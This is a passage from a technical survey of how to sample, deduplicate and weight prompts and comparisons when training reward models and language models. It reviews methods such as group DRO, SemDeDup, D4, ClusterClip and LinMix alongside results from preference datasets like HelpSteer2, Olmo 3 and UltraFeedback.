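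Large weights still add noise when training is short. If a traffic sample is reweighted so that each cluster counts equally, and batches contain 64 comparisons, about half of the batches contain nothing from cluster 4. When a batch contains one comparison from cluster 4, that comparison carries about a third of the total weight, so a single annotator's mistake can noticeably change the update.

### Training for the worst cluster

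Instead of fixing the weights in advance, a developer can let them depend on how badly the model is doing in each cluster. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the largest of the clusters' average losses:

minimise over models: max over clusters k of L_k

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) adapted this to DPO, for groups of people or of topics. Each group starts with a weight. At each step, the algorithm draws a comparison, raises its group's weight by an amount that grows with the loss, rescales the weights to add up to 1, and updates the model with the weighted gradient. With a step size of 0.01, a group whose loss stayed at 0.6 would have about seven times the weight of one at 0.4 after 1,000 steps. In tests on survey opinions from different countries, the method improved results for the worst-off groups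 and narrowed the differences in loss between groups. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that it may lower average performance, and they describe a compromise between the worst-group and average objectives.

A cluster can have a high loss even when more training on it wouldn't help. If annotators split evenly on which of two poems is better, the loss can't fall below 0.69 however good the model is, so the algorithm keeps moving weight towards poetry and away from clusters where the model could still improve. A developer could reduce this problem by subtracting an estimate of each cluster's lowest achievable loss from its measured loss.

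The method also can't resolve a conflict that the model can't represent. In the length example, any positive coefficient raises the loss on summaries and any negative one raises it on chat, so a coefficient of 0 minimizes the worst cluster's loss, however much traffic chat has. Uniform sampling also gives 0.

*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) limits reweighting to mixes of groups within a set distance of their training shares. If that distance is 10 percentage points, a cluster with 1% of the data can rise to at most 11% of the loss. The method also trains the model to handle small changes in prompt embeddings and some wrong labels. It matched or beat ordinary DPO and earlier robust methods in tests where conditions differed from training.

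The accompanying theorem covers a simplified model with fixed features. It bounds the error in the learned parameters by a quantity that shrinks roughly as n_min^(−1/4), where n_min is the number of comparisons in the smallest group. In the running example, n_min is 100 under traffic-proportional sampling, and changing the weights does not alter it. Sampling uniformly instead raises n_min to 2,500 and cuts the bound by a factor of about 2.2.

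Another option is to train a separate model for the group that the main one serves badly. *PAFO* (2026) observes that a reward model trained on mixed data tends to learn the majority's preferences, and fine-tunes a copy of the model on the minority's comparisons. The copy no longer has to fit both groups' preferences, but if the minority has only 100 comparisons, there is very little data to train it on.

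## Deduplication and cluster balancing in language model training

Weights change how much a comparison counts after a developer has paid for it. Developers of language models more often change the mix of data before training, either by deleting near-copies or by drawing more evenly from clusters. Most of their experiments use text that a model learns to imitate rather than preference comparisons, but they show the effects that evening out a dataset can have at a large scale.

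### Deduplication as partial flattening

Deduplication removes repeated prompts but keeps the spread across distinct ones. If 1,000 users paste in the same exam question with small changes, and another 1,000 ask different questions about cooking, deduplication keeps one version of the exam question and all 1,000 cooking questions. Drawing equally from the two clusters would instead keep as many versions of the exam question as cooking questions.

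The number of prompts that deduplication removes depends on how similar two prompts must be to count as duplicates. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. Suppose a log of 10,000 prompts has the same traffic shares as the running example, and the developer looks for duplicates only within clusters. The table gives invented counts of the prompts that remain at different similarity thresholds.

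| Similarity that counts as a duplicate | Prompts kept in clusters 1 to 4 | Sampling shares |
|---|---|---|
| No deduplication | 7,000 / 2,500 / 400 / 100 | 70% / 25% / 4% / 1% |
| 0.95 or more | 2,000 / 1,000 / 300 / 90 | 59% / 29% / 9% / 3% |
| 0.85 or more | 500 / 350 / 150 / 60 | 47% / 33% / 14% / 6% |
| 0.60 or more | 40 / 35 / 25 / 20 | 33% / 29% / 21% / 17% |
| Any similarity | 1 / 1 / 1 / 1 | 25% / 25% / 25% / 25% |

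If d_k is the number of prompts kept in cluster k, the cluster's sampling share is d_k / Σ_j d_j. Without deduplication, this is the traffic share. As the threshold falls, crowded clusters lose a larger fraction of their prompts because more of those prompts have close neighbours. In the last row, each cluster keeps one prompt, so all clusters have equal shares, as under the uniform rule. Flattening the distribution this way also discards many prompts. At a threshold of 0.85, only 1,060 remain, so a developer who wants 10,000 has to start with at least 94,000, and probably more, since a larger fraction of the prompts in a longer log are near-duplicates.

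Deduplication doesn't always increase a small cluster's share. If cluster 4 were 100 copies of one spam message, the strictest threshold would reduce it to a single prompt, and its share would fall from 1% to 0.03%. Without deduplication, the uniform rule would assign 2,500 comparisons to that message. A developer who wants equal draws should therefore deduplicate first, so that the cluster can supply only one prompt.

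Deduplication discards information about how often each prompt occurred, but the developer can keep it by recording how many copies each remaining prompt represents and using that number as an importance weight. However, an annotator's mistake on a prompt that represents 1,000 copies would then count 1,000 times.

### SemDeDup and D4

Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023), in *SemDeDup*, introduced a method of deduplicating by meaning that is still in use:

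1. Embed every example with an existing model.
2. Sort the embeddings into clusters with k-means.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity of every pair within each cluster.
4. From each group of examples above the threshold, keep one and delete the rest.

The clusters only save computation here. With 50,000 clusters of equal size, the number of pairs to check falls by a factor of 50,000. The number of clusters therefore matters much less than it does when drawing equally from each cluster. Going from 10,000 clusters to 70,000 raised the final model's accuracy by about half a point, and the choice of which example to keep from each group made little difference.

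Abbas and colleagues tested SemDeDup on LAION-440M, a collection of 440 million captioned web images. One cluster contained about 307,000 copies of the European Union flag, and another contained about 318,000 copies of an "Image not found" icon. Even with a threshold above 0.999, deduplication removed 20% of the data. Lowering the threshold to 0.93 removed 37%, and lowering it to about 0.88 removed half.

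Removing 37% of the images didn't lower the trained model's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Removing half lowered it from 68.7% to 68.3% and halved the training time. Deleting the same number of images at random lowered accuracy much more. On average over 24 tests, the model trained on 63% of the data did better than the one trained on everything, but individual results ranged from a gain of 15 points on handwritten digits to a loss of 6 on satellite images.

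The gains were smaller on C4, a web-text dataset that its creators had already partly deduplicated. Small language models trained on heavily pruned versions of it needed 10–15% less compute to predict held-out text as well as a model trained on the full data.

*D4* (Tirumala, Simig and colleagues, 2023) uses SemDeDup to remove a quarter of the documents, clusters the rest again, and then deletes those closest to the new cluster centres. The second clustering is necessary because k-means places centres in dense groups of near-copies, such as advertisements for Nike shoes generated from one template, and those centres could otherwise represent real topics. The same bias towards crowded regions splits popular subjects into many clusters.

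A model with 6.7 billion parameters, trained on documents selected with D4 from a pool four times as large as needed, matched random selection in 20% fewer training steps. Its average accuracy on 16 language tasks was also 2% higher. Repeating data can be worthwhile too, if the repeated part is well chosen. A smaller model had a perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) of 16.10 after two passes over half the data, selected with D4. Its perplexity was 16.27 after one pass over a full random sample and 16.39 after two passes over a random half.

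However, D4 always made models worse at predicting held-out web text from the same kind of source as the training data. Such text tends to lie near cluster centres, where D4 deletes the most. Tirumala and colleagues argue that this test is a poor guide to useful ability, because models that did worse on it tended, if anything, to do slightly better on language tasks. That is a fair defence for web pages, since few people need a model to predict advertisements. But if a reward model's target is a chatbot's own traffic, it has to handle prompts from the same source as its training data, and a similar loss would be a serious problem.

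Semantic deduplication has since become routine. NVIDIA offers SemDeDup in its data-curation software, and *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes using a version of it to remove about 30% of a video dataset, partly to make the mix more balanced. *CuraWeb* (2026) reports web-text clusters in which up to 99.96% of documents were duplicates. According to the paper, a fixed similarity threshold such as 0.95 deletes too much near the boundary, so its method uses a weighted vote for pairs with a similarity between 0.90 and 1.00, which preserves more of the valuable technical documents.

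### Equal draws with a limit on repetition

Shao and colleagues tested equal draws directly. Their dataset, Open-Orca, has 4.2 million instructions with answers written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which they sorted into 2,000 clusters with k-means. They then trained Mistral-7B, an open language model, on 5 billion tokens, or nearly three times the size of the dataset, with several sampling methods:

- Random sampling ignores the clusters, so each one appears in proportion to its size.
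- Uniform sampling draws equally from every cluster throughout training.
- ClusterClip, the paper's own method, also draws equally, but drops a cluster once its examples have appeared five times.
- Specific-to-general ordering goes through the whole dataset, starting with the largest clusters. It changes the order of the examples but roughly keeps the overall mix of random sampling.

The table shows scores for language understanding (SuperGLUE), science questions (OpenBookQA), conversation (MT-Bench, graded out of 10 by GPT-4) and school maths (GSM8K).

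| Sampling | SuperGLUE | OpenBookQA | MT-Bench | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 62.11 | 79.80 | 6.60 | 61.49 |
| Uniform | 63.00 | 78.20 | 6.75 | 58.83 |
| ClusterClip | 64.30 | 81.40 | 6.90 | 58.68 |
| Specific-to-general | 64.95 | 80.20 | 7.08 | 62.55 |

Uniform sampling has to repeat small clusters because every cluster must supply 2.5 million tokens, while the average cluster contains only 0.9 million. It went through some clusters more than 30 times. Such a cluster has at most 83,000 tokens, or about 190 examples of average length, which a model can memorise instead of learning something general. ClusterClip takes min(q, 5s) tokens from a cluster of s tokens, with q chosen to fill the budget. Large clusters therefore get equal shares, while the smallest get shares in proportion to their size.

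The limit helped on three of the four tests, but both kinds of equal draw did worse than random sampling on GSM8K, possibly because the examples most useful for arithmetic were in large clusters and equal draws reduce those clusters' shares. Some of the gap may also be noise, since each score on GSM8K's 1,319 problems has a standard error of about 1.3 points.

In the last row of the table, specific-to-general ordering beat random sampling on all four tests and ClusterClip on three of them, without giving small clusters more weight over the whole run. This makes it harder to credit the gains to balance, since the order in which a model sees examples can evidently matter as much as their mix.

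That ordering worked less well in a second experiment, in which Shao and colleagues continued training Llama2-7B on mathematical text. The text formed 100 clusters, and uniform sampling repeated no cluster more than 14 times.

| Sampling | MATH (competition problems) | GSM8K | MMLU (academic subjects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.52 | 25.55 | 48.84 |
| Uniform | 7.62 | 26.00 | 49.98 |
| ClusterClip | 7.90 | 24.79 | 51.05 |
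| Specific-to-general | 6.98 | 23.12 | 48.61 |

With less repetition, uniform sampling beat random sampling on all three tests. In further runs, MMLU accuracy was lower when the repetition limit was one or more than ten, and it barely changed between 50 and 1,000 clusters. Together, the two experiments suggest that balancing can help, but heavy repetition reduces the benefit.

### When random selection is hard to beat

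Many selection methods look good because their inventors tested them on small datasets. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested six of them on two much larger collections: OpenHermes, with over a million instructions from 16 sources, and the English part of WildChat, with about 440,000 conversations. It compared the 10,000 examples each method picked with five random draws of the same size.

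None of the methods was significantly better than random selection. For OpenHermes, the average scores of different random draws varied by more than two points, so an apparent improvement over a single random draw could easily be luck. But the significance test used only six scores per method and would have missed small gains.

Four of the six methods rank examples by quality, and Xia and colleagues also tried picking the best examples within each k-means cluster instead of the best overall. This raised the average score in six of eight cases, by almost five points in one, but all eight results stayed below the average of the random draws. Clustering mainly corrected distortions that quality ranking had introduced into the mix of examples. Random selection avoids these distortions because it preserves the original distribution.

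The quality of individual examples can still matter. When the researchers chose long examples from each cluster in proportion to its size, Llama3-8B did better than with any of the random draws, but Qwen2-7B did no better than usual.

None of these methods draws equally from clusters, so their results don't test the uniform rule. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) came closer by drawing equally from the data sources in the instruction pools behind Tülu 2 and Tülu 3, two open language models. If a small source ran out, the others shared the rest of its quota. The table compares this with a random draw, which takes from each source in proportion to its size.

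| Pool and sample size | Draw | GSM8K | Code | Chat (AlpacaEval) | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2, 326,000 | Proportional | 18.0 | 25.7 | 33.9 | 44.5 |
| Tülu 2, 326,000 | Equal | 21.8 | 32.2 | 43.2 | 47.5 |
| Tülu 3, 939,000 | Proportional | 81.2 | 76.4 | 75.6 | 74.6 |
| Tülu 3, 939,000 | Equal | 76.0 | 87.2 | 72.4 | 74.7 |

Equal draws clearly helped on the first pool, where two large collections, FLAN and Open-Orca, supply most of the examples. On the second pool the averages were almost the same, but with equal draws the code score rose 11 points and the maths score fell 5.

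Most of the automated methods in the study did worse than equal random draws. The best one, RDS+, selects training examples whose internal representations in a language model resemble those of sample questions from the intended tasks. It averaged 50.9 on the first pool and 76.1 on the second. Its results depended heavily on the sample questions, and choosing the right ones made more difference here than evening out the sources. When Ivison and colleagues used questions from Arena Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts, to select from the Tülu 3 pool, the chat score rose to 84.5 but the average fell to 67.3.

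More recent results in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) also favour simple selection. Training on 15,607 examples chosen for well-structured reasoning gave a score of 69.5, while training on the same number chosen at random gave 69.0. Training on all 62,562 examples also gave 69.5.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2024) are more favourable to clustering in *Diversify and Conquer*. They selected 10,000 of the 196,000 instructions in the WizardLM dataset, trained Llama-2-7B on them and averaged its scores on six tests.

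| Selection method | Average score |
|---|---|
| k-center, which spreads the sample over the embedding space | 42.7 |
| Random | 43.8 |
| Random within k-means clusters | 45.2 |
| Favouring high-quality examples within clusters | 46.2 |
| The same, adjusting cluster shares during training | 46.9 |

The third row is weak evidence for cluster balancing because Yu and colleagues gave each cluster a quota in proportion to its size. On average, the mix is the same as in a random draw. The quotas only remove chance variation in the number of examples from each cluster, which is small when a random draw would take about 100, give or take 10. The 1.4-point gain is also the best result from several cluster counts, and it is smaller than the differences among the random draws of Xia and colleagues, so luck could explain much of it.

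The k-center method is a better test of extreme flattening. It picks examples so that no point in the dataset is far from a chosen one, however crowded each region is, and it did worse than random selection on all six tests. Yu and colleagues also found that using more clusters produced a higher percentage of low-quality clusters. Adjusting the cluster shares during training worked best for Llama-2, but with Llama-3-8B it scored slightly below random selection (59.6 against 59.9), while fixed quotas scored 61.2.

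### Finding the mix by experiment

A developer can train many small models on different data mixes and see which does best, instead of choosing between proportional and equal shares in advance. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) describes this approach as a measurable allocation problem. The groups being mixed, usually called domains, can be websites, subjects or clusters of embeddings.

Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk (2026), in *LinMix*, divided 200 billion tokens of web text into 24 topics, and also into 288 combinations of topic and format. For the finer division they trained 1,024 small models and fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's score from its mix:

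predicted score = β_1 α_1 + β_2 α_2 + … + β_K α_K

A domain's β measures how much it contributes to a chosen test. Baniecki and colleagues also capped each domain at about six times its natural share, so that they never had to repeat a text when training the final billion-parameter model.

With 288 domains, the resulting mix raised accuracy from 43.6% to 51.1% on the science questions of ARC, and from 54.1% to 61.5% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The natural mix corresponds to proportional sampling, which can therefore be far from the best choice for a particular test. The comparison doesn't include an equal mix, so it doesn't show whether equal shares would be better.

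The best mix follows neither rule. A linear formula has no diminishing returns, so its best mix fills the most valuable domains to their caps and leaves out nearly everything else. With 24 topics and HellaSwag as the target, only health, home and hobbies, food, and adult content remained. Replacing α_k with log α_k adds diminishing returns, so every domain with a positive β_k gets a share proportional to β_k, unless it reaches its cap. This version added four topics, including games and social life, and improved the results. The earlier logarithmic rule for reward models has the same form, with γ_k b_k in place of β_k.

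The best mix also changed with the test. For the larger, 4-billion-parameter models, LinMix reduced the share of code and maths when targeting HellaSwag and raised the share of maths and science when targeting GSM8K. An earlier method, RegMix, chose similar mixes for every target. Its mix scored 13.5% on GSM8K, compared with 21.4% for the natural mix and 33.7% for LinMix. Baniecki and colleagues trained each final model only once, so small differences may be noise, but these gaps are large.

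Training the 1,024 small models for the search took about four times as much compute as training one of the billion-parameter models they were meant to improve. This estimate multiplies parameters by training tokens, a standard way to measure training compute. To justify the search, a developer has to reuse the results for several models or for a much larger one.

Researchers disagree on how finely to divide the data. LinMix did much better on HellaSwag with 288 domains than with 24. *Rethinking Data Mixing from the Perspective of Large Language Models* (2026), which groups texts by their effect on the model, found that predictions improved as the number of groups rose from 7 to 11 but became much worse beyond that. According to the paper, this is probably because too many groups split coherent patterns into inconsistent pieces.

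### What carries over to reward models

Deduplicating prompts before labelling makes even more sense for a preference dataset than for web text, because it saves annotators' time as well as computing. But a repeated prompt, unlike a repeated web page, can come with two new answers that give the reward model new information, so it may be better to keep a few prompts from each group of duplicates than to keep only one. Before treating two examples in an existing dataset as redundant, the developer should compare their answers as well as their prompts.

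A loose threshold is also riskier for prompts. The two questions about ibuprofen, for an adult and for a three-month-old, could easily count as duplicates, and the method might drop the one about the infant, where a wrong answer is more dangerous. Abbas and colleagues found that it made no difference which duplicate they kept, but they measured this with average accuracy on images, which barely changes when one unusual example is lost.

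Overfitting should be less of a problem with preference data than it was in ClusterClip's experiments, because a developer who buys comparisons can usually label new prompts rather than repeat old ones. With 400 clusters and 10,000 comparisons, uniform sampling needs only 25 different prompts per cluster. It might therefore do better here than it did on Open-Orca. If a cluster runs out of prompts, a limit of five repetitions is probably too high, because the reward model behind Command A got much worse on its second pass through the data.

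Finding the mix by experiment could also work, since reward models train on far less data than language models. The developer would need a pilot set with comparisons from every cluster and a test set whose mix matches the target.

The choice of target is the biggest obstacle to applying these results. Most of the studies average a handful of benchmarks with equal weight, which favours methods that spread data evenly over skills. The proportions in their training pools usually reflect how researchers assembled them rather than what users ask for. WildChat, which Xia and colleagues used, is an exception, but they still tested the resulting models on standard benchmarks.

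Weighting test scores by traffic can reverse a result. Suppose 90% of a chatbot's traffic is general conversation and 10% is code, and that Ivison and colleagues' AlpacaEval and code scores measure how well a model handles each. On the Tülu 3 pool, equal draws raised the unweighted average of the seven tests by 0.1 points, but they would lower this chatbot's traffic-weighted score by 1.8 points.

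## What preference datasets do and what their experiments found

Developers of preference datasets usually start close to one of the two sampling rules, then adjust the mix with filters, caps and trial and error. Several have also compared different mixes, usually by training a language model directly on the pairs with DPO. This tests how well the trained model writes, and is only indirect evidence of how accurately a reward model would rank answers.

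### How developers choose their prompts

HelpSteer2 comes closest to sampling evenly across clusters. Wang and colleagues took more than 95% of its prompts from ShareGPT, sorted them into about 1,000 topics with BERTopic and sampled uniformly from each topic. They then balanced the sample by complexity, which a language model had rated on a five-point scale. They gave the highest level twice the weight of each of the others, so the most complex prompts made up a third of the sample.

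The second step partly undoes the first. Suppose 10% of the prompts had the top rating beforehand. Raising them to a third of the sample multiplies their share by 3.3 and reduces the share of the other prompts to 0.74 of what it was. If two topics started with equal numbers of prompts, one in which half the prompts have the top rating then gets about 2.75 times as many as one with none.

Filtering also changed the mix of prompts. Wang and colleagues removed non-English prompts, as well as prompts containing code because their annotators had no coding expertise. After labelling, they dropped about 10% of the samples because annotators' helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points.

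OpenAI drew InstructGPT's prompts from traffic and took at most about 200 from each organisation. This cap doesn't limit the number of prompts on one topic. If 50 customers all use the model to write advertisements, they can still supply 10,000 advertising prompts.

The baseline in *Olmo 3* was a sample of 100,000 prompts that the paper calls near-uniform. Here "uniform" means that every prompt in the pool had the same chance of selection, so larger sources supplied more prompts. The exception was WildChat, which was capped at 35%. The reason given in a footnote is that anyone who read WildChat prompts for a month would cap them too.

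In the final dataset of about 260,000 prompts for the version of Olmo 3 that answers without long reasoning, WildChat supplies only 12%. The mix follows neither traffic nor equal shares. Code and maths make up 26%, whereas programming, maths and data analysis accounted for 4.6% of ChatGPT requests in September 2026. The Olmo team also removed or reduced some kinds of WildChat prompt, including requests for images and excessive greetings.

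Another option is to balance prompts by the qualities they can test instead of by topic. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *STAGE*, listed 15 such qualities, including accuracy, creativity and candour. A language model marked which qualities each prompt could reveal differences in. The researchers then drew 20,000 prompts, with about the same number for each quality, because common requests would otherwise crowd out rare ones.

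One prompt can test several qualities. If the average prompt tested five, 20,000 prompts would provide about 6,700 for each quality, compared with 1,333 if each prompt tested only one. Balancing qualities therefore takes fewer prompts than balancing separate clusters. However, Tong and colleagues used the prompts for reinforcement learning, with a fixed language model as the judge. They didn't train a reward model on the prompts or compare the balanced sample with an unbalanced one.

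### Adding and removing kinds of prompt

The Olmo team removed one kind of prompt at a time from its baseline mix, and also tried replacing half of the mix with 50,000 prompts of a single kind. It trained a language model on each resulting mix with DPO. The table shows scores on two programming tests (HumanEval and LiveCodeBench), competition maths (MATH) and chat (AlpacaEval), along with the average across all nine tests.

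| Prompts | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench | MATH | AlpacaEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 70.0 | 13.8 | 56.2 | 29.8 | 50.1 |
| Baseline mix | 68.5 | 17.0 | 67.3 | 45.4 | 54.3 |
| Without code | 65.9 | 17.7 | 67.9 | 40.6 | 53.6 |
| Without maths | 67.0 | 20.4 | 67.2 | 42.9 | 54.4 |
| Without chat | 59.3 | 21.2 | 67.6 | 39.3 | 53.1 |
| Without instruction following | 48.3 | 18.7 | 66.3 | 34.8 | 50.3 |
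| Half code | 51.7 | 18.0 | 65.9 | 36.3 | 51.1 |
| Half maths | 66.7 | 17.5 | 66.4 | 42.6 | 53.3 |
| Half chat | 68.3 | 15.6 | 65.7 | 44.7 | 53.0 |

(The "half" rows contain slightly more than half of the named kind, since the baseline prompts include some too.)

Adding more prompts of one kind seldom improved the score on the matching test. Extra maths prompts lowered the MATH score by 0.9 points, and extra chat prompts lowered the AlpacaEval score by 0.7. Extra code prompts raised the LiveCodeBench score by one point but lowered the HumanEval score by 16.8. The average score fell by 3.2 points, and HumanEval accounts for 1.9 of them.

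Having fewer other prompts can't by itself explain the HumanEval result. Adding extra maths or chat prompts also halved the rest of the baseline, but the HumanEval score barely changed. Removing instruction-following prompts lowered the score by 20 points, while removing code prompts lowered it by less than three.

According to the paper, a prompt's subject often doesn't match what the model learns from the difference between the two answers. Many of Olmo 3's pairs combine an answer from a 32-billion-parameter model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. For a coding prompt, the two answers might differ mainly in whether the code runs, how well they follow the requested format, or how long they are. This is also why gradient clusters can differ from topic clusters, and it makes a plan based only on topic shares less reliable.

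The team then used what it had learned from these tests to design nine mixes by hand. It reports that they outperformed the baseline, and it chose the final mix based on their results. The winning mix's score somewhat overstates its quality because it was the highest of nine. If all nine were equally good and chance gave their scores a standard deviation of half a point, the highest would average about 0.7 points above their true level. The team acknowledges that the exact best proportions are hard to find systematically.

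*Olmo 3* also found that DPO performance rises with the number of pairs up to a point that depends on the task, then falls. In the allocation formulas, additional comparisons help less and less but never do harm. If a common cluster already has more comparisons than is best for it, moving some elsewhere won't hurt performance on that cluster and may improve it.

### Training on one source of prompts at a time

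UltraFeedback is a preference dataset that takes its prompts from several sources but has GPT-4 judge all of the answers. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained the same 13-billion-parameter model separately on the prompts from each source. Because the labelling method stays the same, this isolates the effect of the prompts better than comparing whole datasets does.

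| Prompt source | Pairs | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following | Average of six categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 0 | 45.1 | 56.6 | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| FLAN | 20,939 | 46.3 | 62.4 | 91.3 | 48.9 | 58.9 |
| ShareGPT | 19,948 | 43.9 | 60.2 | 87.5 | 50.3 | 57.9 |
| Evol-Instruct | 10,000 | 47.5 | 58.4 | 90.6 | 48.7 | 58.1 |
| UltraChat | 9,929 | 47.5 | 59.9 | 89.9 | 48.1 | 58.6 |
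| FalseQA | 2,339 | 44.0 | 60.8 | 92.2 | 45.5 | 57.8 |
| TruthfulQA | 811 | 44.5 | 55.7 | 91.6 | 45.4 | 56.7 |
| All of UltraFeedback | 60,908 | 45.9 | 69.3 | 91.9 | 52.8 | 61.0 |

Five of the six sources led the others in at least one category. ShareGPT, which consists of real conversations with ChatGPT, gave the best instruction following and the worst safety. The complete dataset had the highest average, and Ivison and colleagues conclude that a diverse set of prompts is important. But the complete dataset is about three times as large as the largest single source, so its size could explain much of the gain.

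Datasets with about the same number of pairs produce similar average scores. Evol-Instruct and UltraChat, with about 10,000 pairs each, differ by half a point. In a related test, Ivison and colleagues kept the size at 10,000 pairs and varied the strength of the models that wrote the answers, which changed the average by up to 0.8 points. The source of the prompts therefore seems to have more effect on which skills improve than on the overall score.

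Real prompts have a clearer advantage when the test consists of similar prompts. In *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the same 8-billion-parameter model to make two training sets, one with real prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and the other with synthetic prompts written by a language model. A large reward model, instead of human annotators, scored several answers to each prompt, and the researchers paired the best answer with another chosen at random.

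The same reward model that had supplied the labels then scored the trained models' answers to 1,024 new LMSYS prompts, so the test directly measured how well training had achieved its goal. Over three runs, the model trained on LMSYS prompts earned higher rewards and beat the starting model more often. On MT-Bench, a standard set of chat questions, the scores varied too much between runs to show a difference.

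This result supports matching the training prompts to the target, which favours traffic-proportional sampling if the target is traffic. However, Sun and colleagues didn't compare proportional sampling with equal draws from each cluster. An equal draw from clusters of LMSYS prompts would still consist of real prompts from the same users, and might lose much less than the synthetic set did. They also trained language models rather than reward models in this comparison.

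### Keeping the same fraction of every cluster

Wang, Tong and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind HelpSteer2, tested clustering in *BPO* on two preference datasets, SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF. They embedded the prompts, formed 100 clusters with k-means, and kept the 10% of each cluster nearest its centre. Each cluster therefore keeps its original share, as with Yu and colleagues' proportional quotas. The method favours typical prompts and doesn't test equal shares.

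The table compares DPO training on the full datasets with training on the selected 10%. The AlpacaEval score is the trained model's win rate against an older OpenAI model.

| Model and dataset | MT-Bench, all prompts | MT-Bench, 10% | AlpacaEval, all prompts | AlpacaEval, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, SafeRLHF | 4.90 | 5.12 | 36.8% | 45.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, HH-RLHF | 4.71 | 4.11 | 18.1% | 20.1% |
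| Llama-2-13B, SafeRLHF | 5.40 | 5.38 | 48.1% | 46.7% |
| Llama-2-13B, HH-RLHF | 5.79 | 5.14 | 21.5% | 22.9% |

MT-Bench scores fell in three of the four cases, while AlpacaEval scores rose in three. On SafeRLHF, Llama-3-8B scored about the same on MT-Bench with 1% of the prompts (5.07) as with 20% (5.05). Wang, Tong and colleagues report that selecting prompts near cluster centres consistently beat selecting the same number at random. These results suggest that many pairs in these datasets are redundant or unhelpful, but they give little guidance on how many pairs each cluster should get.

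By contrast, CluSTER keeps the examples farthest from each cluster's centre, and D4 deletes documents close to it. Neither method selects preference data, so the results don't strictly conflict. But a method that keeps only central prompts could easily drop the question about ibuprofen for a three-month-old.

If a small cluster has only 100 distinct prompts and the uniform rule gives it 2,500 comparisons, the developer could collect 25 comparisons on each prompt. In the same experiments, Wang, Tong and colleagues tried a similar approach with the selected 10% of HH-RLHF, using an average of 12 newly generated pairs for each prompt. For Llama-3-8B, this raised the MT-Bench score from 4.11 to 4.42 and AlpacaEval from 20.1% to 25.3%.

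Training on the full dataset, which has nearly ten times as many prompts and one pair per prompt, gave a better score on MT-Bench (4.71) but a worse one on AlpacaEval (18.1%). GPT-4 scored the new answers, so the labels changed along with the number of pairs per prompt. The comparison can't show which plan makes better use of a fixed annotation budget.

The two answers in each extra pair also need to differ enough. On SafeRLHF, pairs of ordinary answers lowered the MT-Bench score from 5.12 to 4.40, because the model's answers were nearly all safe and differed little. When the researchers used jailbreak prompts to produce half of the answers, the score rose to 5.19.

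The complete BPO method then clusters these generated pairs by their gradients and again keeps the 10% of each cluster nearest its centre. For Llama-3-8B on HH-RLHF, the 3,312 pairs it kept gave an MT-Bench score of 5.48, compared with 4.21 for a random selection of about the same size. On SafeRLHF, the scores were 5.45 and 5.02. These are the strongest results for grouping preference data by its effect on the model. They support clustering by gradient, but not sampling evenly across clusters, because this step also takes the same fraction of each cluster rather than the same number of pairs.

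### What happened with reward models

Ivison and colleagues trained one reward model only on UltraFeedback and another on 260,000 pairs from six datasets. The larger set had 60,908 pairs from each of the four largest datasets and every pair from HelpSteer (9,270) and a maths dataset (6,949). In effect, they sampled the six sources equally, except that the two smallest had too few pairs for an equal share.

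| Reward model | RewardBench | Best of 16 answers | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion parameters, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 62.2 |
| 13 billion parameters, six datasets | 79.8 | 58.3 | 61.6 |
| 70 billion parameters, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 62.8 |
| 70 billion parameters, six datasets | 73.9 | 60.6 | 61.8 |

The third column gives average scores when the reward model picks the best of 16 answers, and the last gives average scores of a language model trained against the reward model. The scores in these two columns come from different sets of tests, so they aren't comparable with each other.

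The broader data raised the smaller reward model's RewardBench score by 18.8 points but lowered the trained language model's average by 0.6. With the larger reward model, it barely changed the RewardBench score and lowered the language model's average by one point. The broader dataset also had over four times as many pairs and different kinds of labels, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of balance. It does show that a developer who picks a prompt mix by its RewardBench score may not improve the final chatbot.

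HelpSteer2's results are strong but hard to attribute to uniform sampling. A 70-billion-parameter reward model trained on its 10,000 pairs scored 88.8% on RewardBench. The same base model scored 79.1% when trained on the Open Assistant dataset, 73.9% on HH-RLHF and 66.1% on the original HelpSteer. HelpSteer2 also had newer answers and at least three annotators per answer, compared with one in HelpSteer. The HelpSteer2 reward models learned to predict ratings on five scales instead of fitting the Bradley–Terry model to choices.

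Those results suggest that reward models apply much of what they learn on one subject to others. Wang and colleagues had filtered out prompts with program code, but the HelpSteer2 model still scored 90.7% on RewardBench's Reasoning category, which Ivison and colleagues say consists mainly of coding tasks. Some coding requests may have passed the filter, and the base model had already seen a lot of code. Even so, a reward model won't necessarily perform badly on a cluster with few comparisons.

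### Prompts for reinforcement learning

A developer can also change the prompts used in reinforcement learning while keeping the same reward model. Ivison and colleagues did this for school maths problems. Accuracy rose from 46% to 62% with a 70-billion-parameter reward model and prompts from the maths test's own training set. With the smaller UltraFeedback reward model, prompts from outside UltraFeedback gave worse results than UltraFeedback prompts. They suggest that the weaker reward model generalised poorly to prompts unlike its training prompts.

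They then added 20,000 maths prompts and 20,000 coding prompts to the UltraFeedback prompts and drew a sample of the original size from the enlarged pool. The average score across all tests fell by 0.3 to 0.7 points with all four reward models. Scores on maths and coding rose in some cases and fell in others. When they repeated the experiment on a newer base model, Llama 3 8B, with the larger UltraFeedback reward model, the average fell from 65.8 to 58.9.

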